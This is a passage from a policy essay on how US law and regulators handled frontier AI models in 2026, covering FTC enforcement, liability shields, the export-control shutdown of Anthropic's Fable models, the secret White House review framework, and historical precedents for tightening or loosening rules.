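Regulators can act when no individual has a good claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that on 14 October the FTC sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It also planned to make executives testify. The investigation is a good test of the claim that existing law is enough, because the FTC is using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices rather than an AI statute.

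The FTC's power is broad. If a company told customers that its models were securely contained when it knew they weren't, the FTC could call that deceptive. The agency can also sometimes act before harm occurs, because a practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The investigation already seems to worry its targets. Axios reported later in October that Anthropic had said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed.

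The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but its penalties are limited. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation. It must first obtain an order and then catch the company breaking it. In 2021 the Supreme Court also removed the agency's most direct way to recover consumers' money. These limits weaken deterrence more for a frontier developer that can afford years of litigation than for a small firm that fears any order. The law also doesn't easily cover harm to people who never bought anything from the developer.

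How much existing regulators deter frontier developers depends heavily on who runs them. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan ordered a review of FTC investigations that might burden AI companies, yet by October 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was echoing the view that companies should not release unsafe systems. Officials can evidently apply general law to frontier developers when they want to, but a developer deciding in 2025 how much to spend on security would have had little reason to expect that they would.

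### Shielding developers from their users' crimes

Some of the strongest opponents of rules before release also want to limit liability afterwards. The White House framework of March 2026 would stop states from penalising developers for what third parties do with their models. According to Reason, the White House also warned Congress against "open-ended liability" in rules on harmful content. If a state can neither require a safeguard before release nor make a developer pay for omitting it, little remains to deter careless developers.

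The defenders argue that the user is the wrongdoer. Nobody expects a carmaker to compensate the victims of a bank robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars. A developer also receives only a small part of the value that millions of honest users get from a model. If it has to pay for every crime, it may refuse useful requests from those users, including a hospital's security staff.

This is a good argument against making developers pay for every misuse. It is a less persuasive reason for a general shield, because tort law already distinguishes between crimes that a developer should have foreseen and those it could not have prevented. A shield would mostly protect developers who would otherwise lose in court, including careless ones. The criminal may also be penniless or impossible to find, leaving the victim with nobody to sue. The argument does not apply when the user is the victim,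 or when there is no user, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

When Congress has limited liability for physically dangerous products, it has often kept checks that apply before any harm occurs. The law caps liability for nuclear accidents, but reactors need a licence. Vaccine makers are protected from many lawsuits, but the government approves vaccines and runs a compensation fund. Gun makers have broad immunity for crimes committed with their products, but dealers need a licence and must run background checks on buyers. Section 230 is the obvious exception, because it shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post without requiring a licence or prior approval. It offers little reassurance to people who worry about what social networks became.

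A possible compromise is a safe harbour, which gives a developer some protection from lawsuits if it follows a recognised standard. Ohio has offered this since 2018 to companies that suffer data breaches despite following an approved cybersecurity framework. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one for developers of AI used by professionals such as doctors, provided they publish technical details of their models. A safe harbour would give careful companies some certainty and other companies a reason to improve.

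A safe harbour from liability is only as good as the standard a developer must meet to qualify. If a developer could qualify by following a framework it wrote itself, it could gain immunity by making modest promises. Rogers's study of medical devices gives another reason for caution, because serious harms fell after companies lost the defence that they had complied with federal rules. A narrower safe harbour seems better. It would protect a compliant developer from punitive damages but still require it to compensate the people it harms.

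### Verdicts, premiums and payouts

Developers would learn far more from an appeals court ruling on foreseeable misuse than from another settlement. The case for relying on tort law would be much stronger if courts regularly held developers responsible for crimes they could cheaply have prevented. If claims kept failing because plaintiffs couldn't prove causation, liability would be a weak deterrent even for harms that developers can afford to pay for.

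Researchers could also check whether liability changes what companies do. The EU's new directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so they could compare safeguards before and after that date, and between European and American versions of the same product. They could look at how large a discount insurers give for particular security measures, as evidence of whether insurers can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Bankruptcy records would show what share of their losses victims recover.

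None of this would show that liability can deter a trillion-dollar catastrophe, because a developer can't lose more than its assets. Anyone who defends relying on liability for such losses would have to show either that they are practically impossible or that developers take expensive precautions for reasons other than money. Some developers plausibly do. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026 without a court order, but a government can't assume that every competitor will do the same.

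## Does a permissive regime tighten when it needs to?

The case for permissive regulation doesn't require liability to stop every danger, because a government can add rules once a harm is clear. Critics doubt that governments do this well. Some expect the permissive default to become hard to change as companies build their businesses on it and users come to depend on the products. Others expect officials to do nothing for years and then suddenly impose strict limits, using whatever legal power they can find.

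American policy on frontier models in 2026 is the best test so far. The federal government began the year trying to get rid of state AI laws. By the end of June its officials were helping to decide who could use the newest models of two American companies.

### From a voluntary review to an export ban

| Date (2026) | Step | Legal basis | What a developer could contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 calls for a voluntary review of new models | The president's general authority; the order names no statute for the review | Nothing, but it could decline to take part |
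| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | Export-control law, on a disputed reading | The restriction, through private talks or a lawsuit on narrow grounds |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the first release of GPT-5.6 | None; officials made a request | Nothing, but it could refuse |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions on Anthropic | The same export-control law | The terms, in private talks |
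| Early August | The White House finishes the review framework | None published | Very little, since most developers have not seen the text |

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, prompted these steps because its skill at finding flaws in software alarmed officials. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic policy co-ordinator, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, a law and policy site. President Trump was due to sign a much milder order in late May but pulled it hours before the ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. The version he signed on 2 June was nearly identical, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

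That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". The head of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were covered. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government and the developer would choose together. The public could wait considerably longer than a month for the model, because the partners' early access comes after those 30 days.

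The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A Just Security essay points out that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer that wanted a review and didn't get one would have no remedy.

Ten days later the government stopped relying on voluntary cooperation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its public model Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. The nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the government's records, puts the deadline at ninety minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way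 to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what happened. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had got past Fable's safeguards and that this produced a usable cyberweapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow way round the safeguards, which exposed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

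### Whether using a chatbot is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the letter fits badly with the regulation it cited. That regulation covers military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered every foreign national and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

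It is also doubtful that answering someone's question counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. In 2016 the bureau that runs export controls said that potential access to a technology alone was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

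The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This does happen, and Anthropic itself has complained about it. But the rules on releases to foreigners exclude object code, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from it. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover it.

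A Biden administration rule put model weights on the export-control list. It was the closest thing the government had to a power prepared in advance, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, a year before the government wanted such a power. The rule would still have been a poor fit, because the weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers.

Anthropic could have sued, but Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court. A company generally has to argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution, and it may lose customers while it waits for a ruling. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. Anthropic negotiated, and a week later the government lifted the controls.

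Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the letter. According to the Atlantic Council, the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and co-ordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. Because the two sides settled these terms privately, the next developer in this position can't tell what it would have to offer.

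### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI complied the next day, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

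The request had no legal force, so OpenAI could refuse it. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product in ninety minutes, which was reason enough to comply without a formal order.

The administration finished the review framework by its August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). It then declined to publish it. Curi pieced together some of the contents from people who had been at White House briefings:

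- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it defines neither term clearly.
- During the 30-day review, the developer limits its own employees' access, keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, so no single agency is responsible for the result.
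- Open models are exempt.

Exempting open models is odd, because nobody can withdraw them after release, so they are where a review beforehand would do the most good. The administration may have reasoned that the best open models are Chinese and beyond its reach. That would limit the benefit of reviewing American open models, but it does not explain why reviewing them would be less useful than reviewing closed ones.

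Protect Democracy sued for the text in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The government cited, among other grounds, a national security exemption that applies only to classified information. In August a White House official had defended the secrecy by saying the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified. Either the framework was classified later or one of the two statements is wrong.

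The government's index of the withheld records lists 28 messages to AI laboratories, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the partners cleared for early access to a model. So officials were still approving early users well after the June emergency had passed. The government is also withholding a draft executive order, which the index cites as the record that deals with the review's legal authority. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists other things that outsiders don't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

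### Fast action, arbitrary licensing or needless retreat

Supporters of permissive regulation can take some comfort from this. An administration that had opposed AI rules for more than a year changed course within weeks of a new danger, and its order took a model offline worldwide in an evening. California took fifteen months to go from the veto of SB 1047 to a law in force. The first Just Security essay calls for a mandatory review, but it also treats the order as a useful start, because a government test of when a model becomes dangerous is a large part of what a mandatory regime would need.

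But the speed depended on luck, because Anthropic is an American company that ran the models on servers it controlled, and it obeyed. It's also unclear whether the government acted against the right model. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities, so if Anthropic's account is correct, an attacker could have switched to one of them that evening.

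The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the review is "voluntary" in name only and amounts to a licensing system that Congress never approved. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the review a licensing regime and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the "worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. Thierer, who has opposed licensing for years, told Semafor that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than what the Biden administration had done.

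Secrecy makes abuse easy to hide. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. Nobody has produced evidence of anything like this, but the public would have no rule to point to if it happened. People are already suspicious of the Anthropic order because the Pentagon was fighting the company in court and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the export controls. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that unpublished rules also favour the companies that have read them.

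"Licensing" slightly exaggerates, since no law stops a developer from releasing a model without a review, and outsiders can't tell what officials would do to one that tried. Otherwise this reading fits the evidence best. It also matches Winter and Bullock's prediction that an unprepared government would panic and regulate badly, though the government was not wholly unprepared, because the Commerce Department already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release. But the government had no rule connecting a test result to a consequence, and no response milder than shutting the model down. A deadline for fixing the weakness might have been enough. Rasser (2026) makes the same complaint about the missing remedies in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

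Others think the government should not have moved from its original policy. The International Center for Law & Economics criticises the June order for focusing on what models can do and argues for "defensive AI", or putting more effort into protection. On this view, taking a good model away from the people who defend networks may leave everyone less safe.

Whether the retreat was needless depends largely on how serious Fable's weakness was, and the government has not published its evidence. The autumn's cyberattacks make it harder to argue that officials had no reason to worry. But some of the attackers relied on open models, which the American framework exempts, so the government may have been right about the danger and still chosen a poor response.

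### Social media, cybersecurity and privacy

Earlier cases suggest when a permissive regime tightens and when it doesn't. Social media, Larouche and Yu's example of risk creep, is the discouraging one. Facebook started in 2004, and the EU adopted the Digital Services Act 18 years later. The US Congress has done much less. It narrowed Section 230 in 2018 to deal with sex trafficking, and in 2025 it required platforms to take down intimate images posted without the subject's consent. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a broader bill to protect children online, but the House let it lapse without a vote.

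By then the platforms had money, lobbyists and billions of users who would notice any change. The harm had also built up slowly, and researchers still argue about how much of it the platforms caused. Social media is therefore a better guide to what will happen with AI's gradual harms, such as pupils learning less, than with a sudden danger like the model that can break into computer networks, which officials reacted to within two months.

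Tightening went better in cybersecurity, where voluntary guidance became binding on federal agencies in just over four years, despite a change of party in the White House. In February 2013 President Obama told NIST, the federal standards agency, to write the guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure. NIST held public workshops and published its Cybersecurity Framework a year later. Many companies adopted it, and in May 2017 President Trump ordered every federal agency to use it.

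But the duty applied only to agencies, which a president can already command. The framework is still voluntary for most private companies, although some states reward its use. Ohio, for example, offers companies that use it protection from lawsuits over data breaches.

The Obama administration tried something similar for privacy and failed. In February 2012 it published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, with seven principles that included security and people's control over their own data. It asked Congress to turn these into law and meanwhile invited companies and campaigners to negotiate voluntary codes. Privacy groups walked out of the talks on facial recognition in 2015. That year the administration published a draft bill. Companies thought it too burdensome, campaigners thought it too weak, and Congress never passed it.

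The cybersecurity guidance succeeded partly because someone already had the legal power to make it binding. It was also public, so organisations could try it for several years before anyone had to follow it. Binding rules on privacy and social media needed an act of Congress, and the companies that would have borne the cost were well organised before Congress tried to pass one. Three cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest asking who could make any given voluntary scheme compulsory, and for whom.

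A president could make the August framework compulsory for the government's suppliers by refusing to buy models that have not gone through the review. This would affect most frontier developers because they want federal contracts. But the framework would be a much worse foundation than the NIST guidance, because other companies can't adopt a text they haven't read and researchers can't point out its mistakes.

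When Congress failed to act on privacy, more than 20 states eventually passed laws of their own. Under a permissive federal regime, states can therefore tighten the rules themselves, but only where federal law doesn't override theirs. Preempting state laws without replacing them with federal rules would remove that option.

### Loosening a precautionary rule

Critics of precaution have a similar worry, that a strict rule will stay in force after the reason for it has gone. In 1973 American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. No president ordered them to repeal the ban until 2025, after engineers had spent decades working on quieter designs.

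Governments have relaxed other strict rules much faster. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon until 1996 and relaxed most of the remaining controls in 2000, under pressure from software companies and lawsuits such as Daniel Bernstein's. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI before they took effect, and the export controls on Fable lasted 18 days.

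The difference seems to lie mostly in who opposed the rule. Encryption had a whole industry behind it, whereas supersonic airliners had few makers and relatively few passengers. Frontier developers are rich and have direct access to the White House, so they would probably soon mount effective resistance to an excessive rule that applied only to them. The same rule applied to start-ups could last for decades. This is a modest argument for accepting more risk of overregulation at the frontier than elsewhere, though it doesn't account for models that nobody develops because of the rule.

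The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation deliberately makes safety standards hard to loosen, but its nine-year expiry date limits how long a mistake could last. Expiry dates can also remove rules that people want to keep. A 2015 law gives legal protection to companies that share information about cyberattacks. That protection lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress had not renewed it in time, according to Protect Democracy. The administration says its new clearinghouse for software flaws relies on that protection.

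### What the next Congress could show

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan many AI bills, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration. Any bill will need Trump's acceptance unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to override his veto, which is why Londono sees an opening for light legislation.

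The first useful evidence can come without Trump's signature, because committee chairs can hold hearings and subpoena the framework and the legal opinion behind it. If a committee with those powers can't obtain a seven-page document after several months, informal regulation of this kind is close to unaccountable. If it obtains the text, outsiders can judge whether the officials who held up GPT-5.6 were applying a standard or making one up.

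A statute would be better evidence that a permissive regime can tighten when it needs to. The Atlantic Council proposes that the government be able to suspend a widely used model only after a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. The finding would go to Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The Center for American Progress also wants access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. If Congress passed something like this in 2027, defenders of permissive regulation could fairly say that the system had gone from the first alarm to a lawful suspension power in less than two years.

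Failure would be harder to interpret. If a bill passes both chambers and Trump vetoes it, the obstacle is one president, who leaves office in January 2029. That would be weak evidence that permissive regimes in general become hard to tighten. If popular bills die in committee after developers lobby against them, AI regulation will look much more like social media regulation. If Congress acts only after a far worse incident, the response should count as late, because the warning came in April 2026.

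A public list of every model that officials delayed would show how often they use their informal power. If each entry gave the reason for the delay, its length and what the developer changed, the list would also show whether the reviews found real dangers. Congress could require such a list without agreeing on anything else about AI, and could let officials withhold the technical details of any weakness until the developer had fixed it.
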